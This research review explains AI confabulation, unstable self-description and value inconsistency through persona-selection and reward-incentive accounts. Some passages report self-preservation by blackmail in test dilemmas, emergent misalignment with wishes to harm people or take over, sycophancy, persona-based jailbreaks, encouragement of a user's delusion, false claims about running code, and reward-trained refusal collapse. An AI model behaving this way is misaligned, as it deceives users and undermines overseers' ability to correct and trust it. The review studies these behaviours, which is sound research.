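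If post-training leaves a distribution of Assistant characters, as this view claims, self-description should be unstable because the conversation changes which character is likely. When the Lisbon user asks how a chatbot can go for a walk, the question makes an AI character likely, and AI characters in recent text often deny having preferences. After a few messages about travel, the traveller becomes likely again. Neither self-description has to describe anything inside the model.

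Philosophers disagree about what it means for a model to "play a character". *Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes three views. Realism holds that the model has the character's mental states, simulationism that the model simulates the character, and fictionalism, which the paper defends, that the character exists only in the text the model generates. If fictionalism is right, "I have always liked Porto" could be true in the story without describing any preference of the model's, just as it is true in the stories that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street, though he never existed.

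Values would also change with the character. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, examined how this works inside two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They offered each model pairs of tasks and used its choices to calculate a preference score for every task. They found a direction in the activations that predicted these scores. In Gemma, they added this direction while the model read one task and subtracted it while the model read the other. The model chose a given task from about 1% to about 99% of the time, depending on the sign and strength of the steering.

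When the researchers told Gemma to play an evil character, its preferences had a weak negative correlation with the default Assistant's (−0.15). The direction they had found for the Assistant still predicted the evil character's preferences to some extent (0.24), and it now ranked harmful tasks above harmless ones. The two characters seem to share some of the machinery behind their preferences while preferring different things, as one would expect if values belong to characters. But the researchers note that the change in preferences was unsurprising, since they had asked for an evil character. It remains open whether the model also changes character when it praises honesty and then recommends a kind lie.

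### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model has moved from its default character. They used three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and 275 roles, including gamers, oracles and ghosts. Each role had five system prompts that told the model to play it. They also prepared 240 questions whose answers should depend on who is speaking, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?"

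Each model answered every question under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another AI model judged whether each answer expressed the role, and the researchers discarded those that didn't. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one list of numbers for each role. They did the same for the model answering as itself, then subtracted the average of all the roles' lists from the model's own list. The result is the Assistant Axis, a direction that points from other characters in general towards the Assistant.

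Comparing the Assistant with everything else was bound to produce some direction, so the researchers also ran a standard statistical analysis that finds the direction along which the roles differ most, without singling out the Assistant. That direction was close to the Assistant Axis in all three models. Consultants and reviewers were at one end, bards and ghosts were at the other, and the default Assistant was almost at the consultants' extreme.

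Steering along the axis changed the models' behaviour. The researchers told Qwen that it was an economist and asked where it came from. Without steering, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Told that it was a debugger, the steered model claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years' experience. Both prompts assigned a role, so the answers are partly role-play. But the prompt was the same with and without steering, so a change in the activations was enough to turn a truthful answer into an invented biography. Qwen usually took on a human identity, while Gemma more often took on nonhuman ones with their own names. With stronger steering, Gemma and Llama began to write mystical prose.

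Part of the axis seems to predate post-training. Lu and colleagues extracted it from the post-trained versions of Gemma and a slightly older Llama, then used it to steer the base models. The base models then wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people, and less often about religious purposes. This fits the claim that post-training selects a character from those the base model can already play.

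To study persona drift, the researchers had three other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects for every pairing of model and simulated user. Models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. They moved furthest when users revealed emotional distress, pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, demanded to know what its experience was like, or asked for writing in a particular voice.

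The measurements only partly support the gradual slide that the word "drift" suggests. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from its previous position. A model may therefore be responding afresh to each message, while the messages themselves become steadily more intense. In one conversation, Qwen had been playing a corrupt information broker, and a few ordinary how-to questions brought it back to the Assistant's usual range.

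A model's distance from the Assistant also roughly predicts how often it will later give harmful answers. Across all the roles, the correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. An angel and a demon, for example, are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives many more harmful answers.

Lu and colleagues then tried to keep models in place with a method they call activation capping. At chosen layers (the successive stages of a model's computation), they replace the activations *h* with

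*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along it, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. If *v* has length 1 and *τ* is 5, then for a model at 3 the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and moves the model up to 5. It leaves a model at 7 unchanged. The researchers set *τ* near the Assistant's average position and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

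Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used a persona to get round the model's safety training. Scores for mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence did not fall. The researchers had compared many settings on these tests and reported the best, so the 60% figure may be slightly too high. They also replayed some worrying conversations. In one, a simulated user came to believe that they were awakening a conscious AI, and Qwen told them, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, Qwen answered the same messages more cautiously and did not encourage the delusion.

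These results support the idea that a model's character has a location in its activations and that shifting this location changes the model's behaviour. They are weaker evidence about the three patterns in ordinary use. The capping tests counted harmful answers, not invented biographies or conflicting values, and all the users in the long conversations were simulated. None of the three models was among the most capable available, and none ran as a reasoning model.

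### Training that changes a whole character

If post-training selects characters, a little training on one bad habit should produce others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained finished models further on a narrow set of examples of insecure code. The models began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational.

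The same thing happens with harmless material. A model that learned to use archaic bird names also gave 38 as the number of US states, which was correct for part of the nineteenth century. A Victorian naturalist would have used both the old names and the old number, although no rule about bird names implies anything about the number of states.

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues found directions in a model's activations for traits such as evil, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and a tendency to hallucinate. They compared the activations when the model showed a trait with those when it showed the opposite. Activations shifted along the same directions whether a trait came from training, a system prompt or examples in the conversation, and adding a direction to the activations produced the trait. Confabulation may therefore be partly a character trait, since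 a general tendency to make things up can rise or fall with the rest of a persona.

Some of these directions appear very early in pre-training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) examined 17 saved stages of the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. They could extract a working direction for evil after only 0.22% of pre-training, and directions from early stages still steered the finished chatbot. Humour took much longer and had barely emerged by the end. The researchers conclude that post-training brings out personas that pre-training has already built. They show this only for a few broad traits, so it may not hold for everything the Assistant does.

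OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) links such a direction to characters in the training text. OpenAI used a tool that breaks activations down into simpler features, and found one that strongly controls emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" because, in pre-training text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports comparable features in four open models. Steering single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers traced the features to web documents about villains and domination.

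A simple explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model learns to give bad answers and this behaviour spreads to other tasks. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) argues instead that a hidden variable governs behaviour across tasks. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports, in its survey of the field, that training data written in character produces stronger and wider misalignment than data that is merely incorrect. The survey also notes two accounts that involve no persona. The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests another possible explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training.

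*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) accepts that the Assistant shifts towards darker characters but proposes that harmful fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. If so, some inconsistent self-descriptions could come from characters blurring together rather than from the model switching between them.

How far a trait spreads also turns out to depend on where in the model the training takes place. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on narrow sets of unsafe advice and measured how often they then gave unsafe advice on other subjects. The rates follow a simple relationship:

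Φ⁻¹(*p*_other) ≈ *α* + *β* Φ⁻¹(*p*_trained)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, and the slope *β* measures how readily the behaviour spreads. For models trained on medical advice and tested on DIY, *β* was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If training raised the unsafe medical rate from 50% to 84%, which is one standard deviation, a DIY rate that started at 16% would rise to about 36% with the steeper slope and about 26% with the shallower one.

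Persona selection doesn't seem to predict this difference, because bad medical advice is the same evidence about the Assistant's character whichever layers the researchers train. A defender could answer that the model settles on a character in its middle layers, so training the last few changes its output but not its character. Mukherjee and colleagues do find that steering produces the most unsafe answers at the middle layers, which fits. But sycophancy spread almost completely to other subjects whichever layers they trained, so this answer is incomplete at best. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) raises the related problem that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent a newly trained persona will be, or whether that persona will explain everything the model does.

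### Identities that fit a machine badly

A character learned from human text comes with human assumptions about what a self is. A person has one body, one continuous memory and a fairly steady personality, and these normally stay together. They are not tied together in an AI system, where the same parameters can run thousands of conversations at once, each conversation usually begins with no memory of the others, and a company may replace the model while keeping the chatbot's name and manner.

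*The Artificial Self* (2026) starts from this mismatch and lists several things a chatbot's "I" could refer to, including the parameters, the current conversation, all the copies now running, the series of versions and the character. The answer to an ordinary question can depend on which one is meant. For example, the answer to "Have we spoken before?" may be no for the conversation and yes for the parameters. Some apparent contradictions in self-description may therefore come from a shift in what "I" refers to, with each statement true of a different thing. The claim about walking around Lisbon is false whichever one is meant, since none of them can walk.

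The paper also tested which identities models accept. Each model received a system prompt describing an identity, then rated switching to each of several alternatives. Models strongly disfavored an identity that contained contradictions. The paper suggests that coherent identities are easier for a text predictor to work with, which fits the persona view well.

A follow-up experiment complicates this. A researcher wrote contradictory versions of six identities and ran 4,200 trials with five models. Every coherent identity still scored better on average than its contradictory version. But models given a contradictory identity in the system prompt usually preferred to keep it, and rated it highest on average in 36 of 48 set-ups. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 accounted for most of these cases. GPT-4o rarely mentioned any inconsistency, while Grok often criticised the contradictions in other identities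 and missed those in its own. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions in its own identity, and sometimes argued that they reflected real uncertainties about what it is.

An incoherent self-description can thus be stable, at least when a system prompt keeps supplying it. If the persona view is right, a model can simulate a character who, like many people, holds contradictory beliefs about itself. The ratings are stated preferences, each from a single reply, so they don't show how a model with a contradictory identity would behave over a long conversation.

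### A model that denies that 3 + 5 = 8

Some contradictions don't resemble the behaviour of any human character. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model checked the sum in its chain of thought and found it correct. In its reply, it first called the sum incorrect, then said it was correct and apologised for the confusion. People make mistakes in arithmetic, but they rarely reverse themselves like this over a sum they have just checked.

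Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was simulating a character with conflicting traits, an Assistant who is knowledgeable but also answers "no" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions. They compare the model to an actor who can't create a believable person from inconsistent stage directions.

Marks and colleagues also attribute other strange behaviour to faults in the simulation rather than to the character. In their account, when a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry", the model lacks the correct number, so the character can't give it. Certain strings of gibberish make models comply with harmful requests, an effect they compare to getting a story's author drunk.

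This defence makes the theory hard to refute with a transcript, because human-like behaviour counts in its favour and any other behaviour counts as a failure of the simulator. Marks and colleagues say that evidence against the theory would be text that serves some purpose other than portraying the character as well as the model can, but a transcript seldom shows which purpose a sentence serves.

The defence is also weaker for 3 + 5 than for "strawberry". Haiku had the right answer in its chain of thought, so an inability to add can't explain the reply. It supposedly couldn't combine two traits, but the only evidence for one of those traits is that the model tends to answer "no" to such questions. A sceptic could say that post-training left the model with a habit of starting these replies with "No", and that calling the habit a character trait adds nothing to the explanation. To test the two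 accounts, researchers could look for a representation of trick questions that is active just before the "No", and suppress it. The character account would gain some support if the contradiction disappeared, while the sceptic's would look better if the "No" depended only on the form of the question.

The persona view is a testable hypothesis about how behaviour spreads during training, but a much looser guide to why a particular reply went wrong. It made two predictions about training that could have failed. The first was that training on insecure code would have different effects depending on whether the user had asked for it, and the second was that directions from a base model would work in the finished chatbot.

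### How much of the behaviour belongs to the character

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a simulation and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is like a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. Between these is a "router", a simple mechanism that learns to choose whichever character earns the most reward.

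The router matters for confabulation because it could produce a false statement without any character lying. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play Alice, who knows what happened and pretends not to. Or it might learn to switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial is sincere, but the system as a whole still withholds something it has learned.

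Some evidence favours the operating-system view. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued with computer code, much as a base model might. A hidden agent with its own goals would presumably show some sign of them outside the chat format. A single agent behind all the personas might also give them some preferences in common, but Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of any among the personas they tested.

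Other evidence is harder to explain on this view. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which the user flips a coin to choose the Assistant's next task. Heads meant a probability problem, which the model likes, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The model had to continue the message as the user, not the Assistant, and it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variations, the model consistently favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, whereas its base model usually gave each outcome about an even chance. The Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, or the model may have acquired preferences of its own.

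Post-trained models also contain some features that their base models lack, many of them related to refusals or to questions about the model's emotions. In one study, these new features made up less than 1% of the total. But Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret with current tools, which would make their theory look better supported than it is.

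Marks and colleagues think the theory could become less accurate as post-training grows. Programs that learn chess or Go by trial and error, with no human games to imitate, become very good at pursuing a goal without playing any character. But post-training grew substantially in 2025, and they did not notice the theory becoming a worse guide to how AI assistants behave. They say this is an intuitive impression, and that much heavier training could still produce goals that don't belong to any persona.

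## The view that training rewards cause the patterns

Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a prompt, a grader gives each one a score, called a reward, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. If graders score a confident invention above an admission of ignorance, or a friendly opinion above a dry disclaimer, the model may invent answers and offer opinions because training rewarded it for doing so. The evidence is best for confabulation, because researchers have changed the reward and seen the rate of false answers change with it.

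Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the best-known version of this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They use "hallucination" for any plausible falsehood, which is broader than confabulation. They argue that pre-training leaves a model prone to certain errors, and that the usual way of grading models then discourages it from answering "I don't know".

### Why pre-training leaves errors

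Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to spell words it has rarely seen. Birthdays follow none. A model that has not seen a particular person's birthday can't work it out from anything else. To make this precise, the paper compares writing true statements with a yes-or-no test called "Is-It-Valid". Half of the items in the test are true statements from the training text, and half are random false ones. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. The statement counts as "valid" if its probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible false statements. The model's error rate when it writes then has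 a lower limit:

error rate ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements, and *δ* measures miscalibration, which is zero in this example. Suppose the training text never gives a certain woman's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, of which 364 are wrong. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. It is right about the false dates but wrong about the true one, which makes up half of the test, so its error rate on the test is 50%. The formula then gives a lower limit of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A date picked at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

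A model is calibrated, in the weak sense needed here, if the statements to which it assigns a probability above the cut-off make up the same share of its output as of the training text. Pre-training pushes *δ*, the difference between the two shares, towards zero, because if the shares differed, scaling those statements' probabilities up or down would fit the training text better.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, proves a theorem about arbitrary facts of this kind, and the 2025 paper extends it to models that can say "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is a new species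 is about 20%. In the same way, the number of facts that appear only once in the text indicates how many facts are missing from it. A calibrated model will write about those missing facts too, and will nearly always get them wrong.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this in controlled simulations. The hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts that appeared only once. They also gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations. Both results are good support for the theorem, which predicts that hallucination depends on one-off facts and calibration.

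The theorem fits the Lisbon chatbot's invented book less well. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the argument published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that most publications appear many times in training text, on web pages, CVs and reference lists. Few should appear only once, yet models are notorious for inventing references. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That may well be right, but it attributes the invented references to poor memory rather than missing facts.

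The theorem also applies only to base models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. The second part of the argument therefore has to explain why post-training doesn't teach models to decline.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average than declining whenever the model has any chance of being right. With a 20% chance, for example, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and declining earns 0.

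Now suppose a wrong answer costs 3 points. The guess earns

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = 0.2 − 2.4 = −2.2

and declining is better. In general, if *p* is the chance of being right and *L* is the penalty, a guess is worthwhile when *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* is above zero. Rearranging gives a confidence threshold:

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure; with a penalty of 3, more than 75% sure; and with a penalty of 9, more than 90% sure. With no penalty, the threshold is zero.

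Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting ignorance. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains made-up facts. They also reran the SimpleQA comparison between o4-mini and GPT-5 mini. o4-mini answered more questions correctly (20.6% to 16.0%), but it also answered far more incorrectly (76.8% to 20.8%). If a correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, their scores would be about −56 for o4-mini and −5 for GPT-5 mini. When both models were instructed to always guess, GPT-5 mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% to 20.2%.

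A further experiment measured how a fix for hallucination affects scores. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its answers were consistent. The software replaced inconsistent answers with "I don't know". The table gives average scores per question before and after the fix.

| Model | Accuracy | Score when an error costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
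| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

A developer would reject the fix for all four models if they looked only at accuracy, but would adopt it for all four if they penalised errors. The experiment doesn't show that any developer has rejected such a fix. In a talk with the same title as the 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala called that work "entirely theoretical". Leaderboards also affect models indirectly, through what developers choose to build and release, so the argument needs separate evidence about the rewards used in training.

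### Experiments that change the reward

The most direct evidence comes from *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which trained copies of the same open model with two rewards. One gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of factual questions that the model answered without search.

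| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Declining scores above an error | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The training method compares each reply with others to the same question. If one reply declines to answer and another is wrong, the right-or-wrong reward gives both −1, so the model learns nothing from the difference between them. The three-way reward scores declining higher than a wrong answer. Since only the reward differed between the two trained copies, it must have caused the gap between 63.3% and 20.5%. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, behaved similarly, though its accuracy fell further.

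Shi, Zhao and Song found in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) that a habit of guessing can spread beyond the subject of the training. They trained four open models on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. The models' rate of refusing unanswerable questions fell, in some cases by 80% or more. The researchers then replaced 10% of the problems with versions that lacked necessary information, and rewarded "I don't know" on those. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B declined 75% of unanswerable mathematics problems, up from none under the standard training. It also declined 70% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, up from 1%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly improved at declining unanswerable mathematics problems, so the reward may only work if a model is capable enough to notice what is missing.

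*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports a similar change in Qwen3-8B, which rarely declined to answer at first. After training with a reward that treated an admission of uncertainty as no worse than a correct answer, it declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set about people and things of varying fame. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms, whereas declining at random should have cut it by about half.

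*KARL* (2026) reports that penalising errors with the same +1, 0 and −1 reward can also make a model decline to answer so often early in training that it stops learning. If every reply to a question is "I don't know", all the replies earn the same reward, so training has no better reply to reinforce.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain a related collapse mathematically in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. If a model answers with probability *p*, the effect of the reward on its tendency to answer is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% but only about 0.01 when *p* is 1%. The same factor also shrinks the second force that developers usually add to pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour. A model that loses points on average by answering can therefore drift towards declining everything, including questions it could get right, and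 then have almost nothing to pull it back. Within ten training steps, models in the paper's experiments stopped answering questions they could still solve. Che and colleagues propose that a model should always give an answer with a confidence figure, and that separate software should decide whether to show the answer.

These collapses complicate the reward view. Under a rule that penalises errors, a perfectly rational test-taker would answer exactly when its confidence passed the threshold, but a model trained with the same rule can stop answering altogether, depending on details of the training method.

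### Telling a model how it will be scored

Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the scoring rule in the question itself, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise decline. The four models they tested mostly declined more often as the stated threshold rose. But without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to decline every question.

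Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, ran a more detailed test on 12 versions of four small open models. With a stated threshold of 75%, they declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed the rate, which fell by 0.8 percentage points. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they scored about 0.04.

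These models are clearly not calculating expected scores and choosing the best option. Rewards may still have made them guess, just as a child who was never praised for saying "I don't know" may keep guessing without thinking about marks. But the lack of calculation suggests that the exam comparison describes how models are trained better than how they answer, at least for small models.

### Warmth, agreement and disclaimers

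The reward for a factual answer can come from an answer key. For conversation there is no key, so developers collect comparisons in which people, or other models, pick the better of two replies. They then train a reward model to predict these choices. In the usual formula, the probability that reply A beats reply B depends on the difference between their rewards, *r*:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

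Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the time raters prefer a reply that agrees with the user to one that politely corrects them. The agreeable reply's reward is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training can turn this slight preference into a strong one. In the standard set-up, optimal training would weight each reply's original probability by e^(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the reply's reward and *β* sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If *β* is 0.1, the odds in favour of agreeing rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that used to give the two replies equally often would then agree 98% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this but pushes in the same direction.

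Training rewards are the usual explanation of sycophancy. In *Uncertainty Collapse in Post-Trained Language Models*, a survey and proposal, the independent researcher Phan (2026) describes research on sycophancy as centred on human feedback that rewards agreeable replies. Phan also cites experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which steering with a direction associated with love made replies more empathetic, and suppressing that direction reduced sycophancy. Phan interprets this to mean that warmth turns into agreement when nothing else in training keeps the model honest.

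Unstable self-description could arise in the same way. When the Lisbon user asks how a chatbot can go for a walk, a developer has good reasons to reward a disclaimer. When the conversation returns to favourite cities, a rater may prefer a reply that gives an opinion. Raters could mark down the contradiction if they read the whole conversation, but they may not notice it if they are comparing two replies to a single message. The invented autobiographies Chen describes also fit this explanation, since they appeared almost only when the user shared an experience and asked for a response in kind.

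All of this evidence is weaker than the evidence on factual questions. The steering experiments tested agreement with users rather than invented pasts, and Chen changed only the prompts, so the rewards stayed the same. The evidence lacks an experiment like Wei and colleagues', in which two copies of a model would receive different rewards for personal anecdotes.

Somewhat closer evidence comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave models the same information about Claude's character either as ordinary documents or as chats in which the Assistant answers a user's question. The models that learned from documents recalled the facts better and made up less. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the chats taught both the facts and a habit of making things up when someone asks about them. They reason that a base model has no prior knowledge of these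 facts, so it has little basis for distinguishing an Assistant that states them confidently from one that is inventing them. They did not test this interpretation separately.

Models answered differently when asked "what do you think" and "what does Claude think". The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that training a model on a self-description can affect its answers to one wording of a question more than another.

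### Conflicting rules

Developers often write a document, called a constitution or model specification, that describes how they want a model to behave, and they use it to produce training signals. If the document calls for both honesty and kindness without ranking them, graders may reward a blunt answer about one bad meal and a kind lie about another, so the model can't learn a consistent ranking of the two values from those rewards.

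Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such gaps on a large scale. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, another model wrote a request in which the two values conflicted, then two more versions in which the user favoured one of the values. In one example, the user wants a paragraph telling the board that a move to cloud computing will definitely cut costs by 50%, with no caveats. Doing the task as asked conflicts with serving the business well. After removing failed attempts and near-duplicates, the researchers had more than 300,000 requests.

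Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a range of possible responses, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and matched each real answer to the closest one. The disagreement on a request is the standard deviation of the twelve scores for whichever of the two values gives the larger figure. If six models score 5 and six score 2, the disagreement is 1.5, which was the researchers' cut-off for high disagreement. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

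To link disagreement between models to the written rules, the researchers used five OpenAI models that share one published specification. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which was one of the five, judged by majority vote whether each answer complied with it. All five models failed to comply on 0.7% of requests where they largely agreed with one another, and on 9.7% where they disagreed most. Clear rules should produce the opposite result, because more varied answers are more likely to include at least one that complies. When the researchers read these cases, they found principles that contradicted each other. In other cases, very different answers all passed, so the rules didn't determine which one to give.

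The 9.7% figure depends heavily on the judges. Each pair of judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and the figure rises to 49.4% if an objection from any one judge counts as a failure. Some judges disagreed because they read the same rule differently, which supports the claim that the rules are unclear but makes the failures harder to count.

This result also doesn't show value inconsistency as defined here, because the study compares different models with each other, and each of the twelve could have firm values that differ from the others'. The researchers found some steady differences between companies, with Claude models tending to favour ethical responsibility and OpenAI's models efficiency. Unclear rules would explain why companies' models differ. They could also plausibly make a single model inconsistent, but showing this would take repeated tests of one model on closely related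 requests.

### Training that carried over and training that did not

If rewards cause bad behaviour, rewarding the right behaviour should stop it. *Teaching Claude Why* is a useful test of this prediction because Kutasov and colleagues could change the training of the models they studied. They tried to stop Claude from acting badly in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which an AI agent can avoid shutdown by blackmailing an engineer.

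Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas very similar to the test, in which the Assistant always behaved well. This reduced its rate of bad behaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. When they used replies in which the Assistant also discussed its values and the reasons for its actions, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this kind of training text, it fell to about 1%.

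Training on dilemmas close to the test didn't carry over well to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on those dilemmas.

Quite different examples worked better. In these, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the Assistant answers carefully, with no decision of its own to make and no tools to use. Three million tokens of this advice did as well on the test as 85 million tokens of the near-identical dilemmas, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the replies mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to follow its constitution more closely, the rate of bad behaviour rose back to 19%.

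Training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories of AIs behaving well, also generalised to new situations. In one set of experiments, it cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few if any of the stories related to blackmail. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning. Still, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly.

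Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Claude's training had accidentally rewarded blackmail and concluded that this was mostly not the cause. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, and in an unfamiliar setting the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pre-training about AIs in dramatic stories. Consistent with this, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name. This explanation is close to the persona view. It also shows that a model can behave well in situations its training has covered and badly in others, even if the bad behaviour was never rewarded. From the outside, this would look like inconsistent values.

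### The invented laptop

Even where a reward clearly matters, it explains only why training favours a behaviour, not which computation produces it. A model that guesses might represent its own uncertainty and answer anyway, or it might not represent its uncertainty at all, and right-or-wrong grading would reward both equally. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an experiment in which the open model Gemma 27B, without any instruction about a threshold, generally answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. The best threshold is zero under right-or-wrong grading and 50% with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. Neither rule predicts 39%, so the scoring alone can't explain Gemma's threshold.

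It is also hard to see what reward would have led o3 to claim that it had run code on its own MacBook Pro. The claim would not help an answer match an answer key, and a rater who noticed it would probably mark it down.

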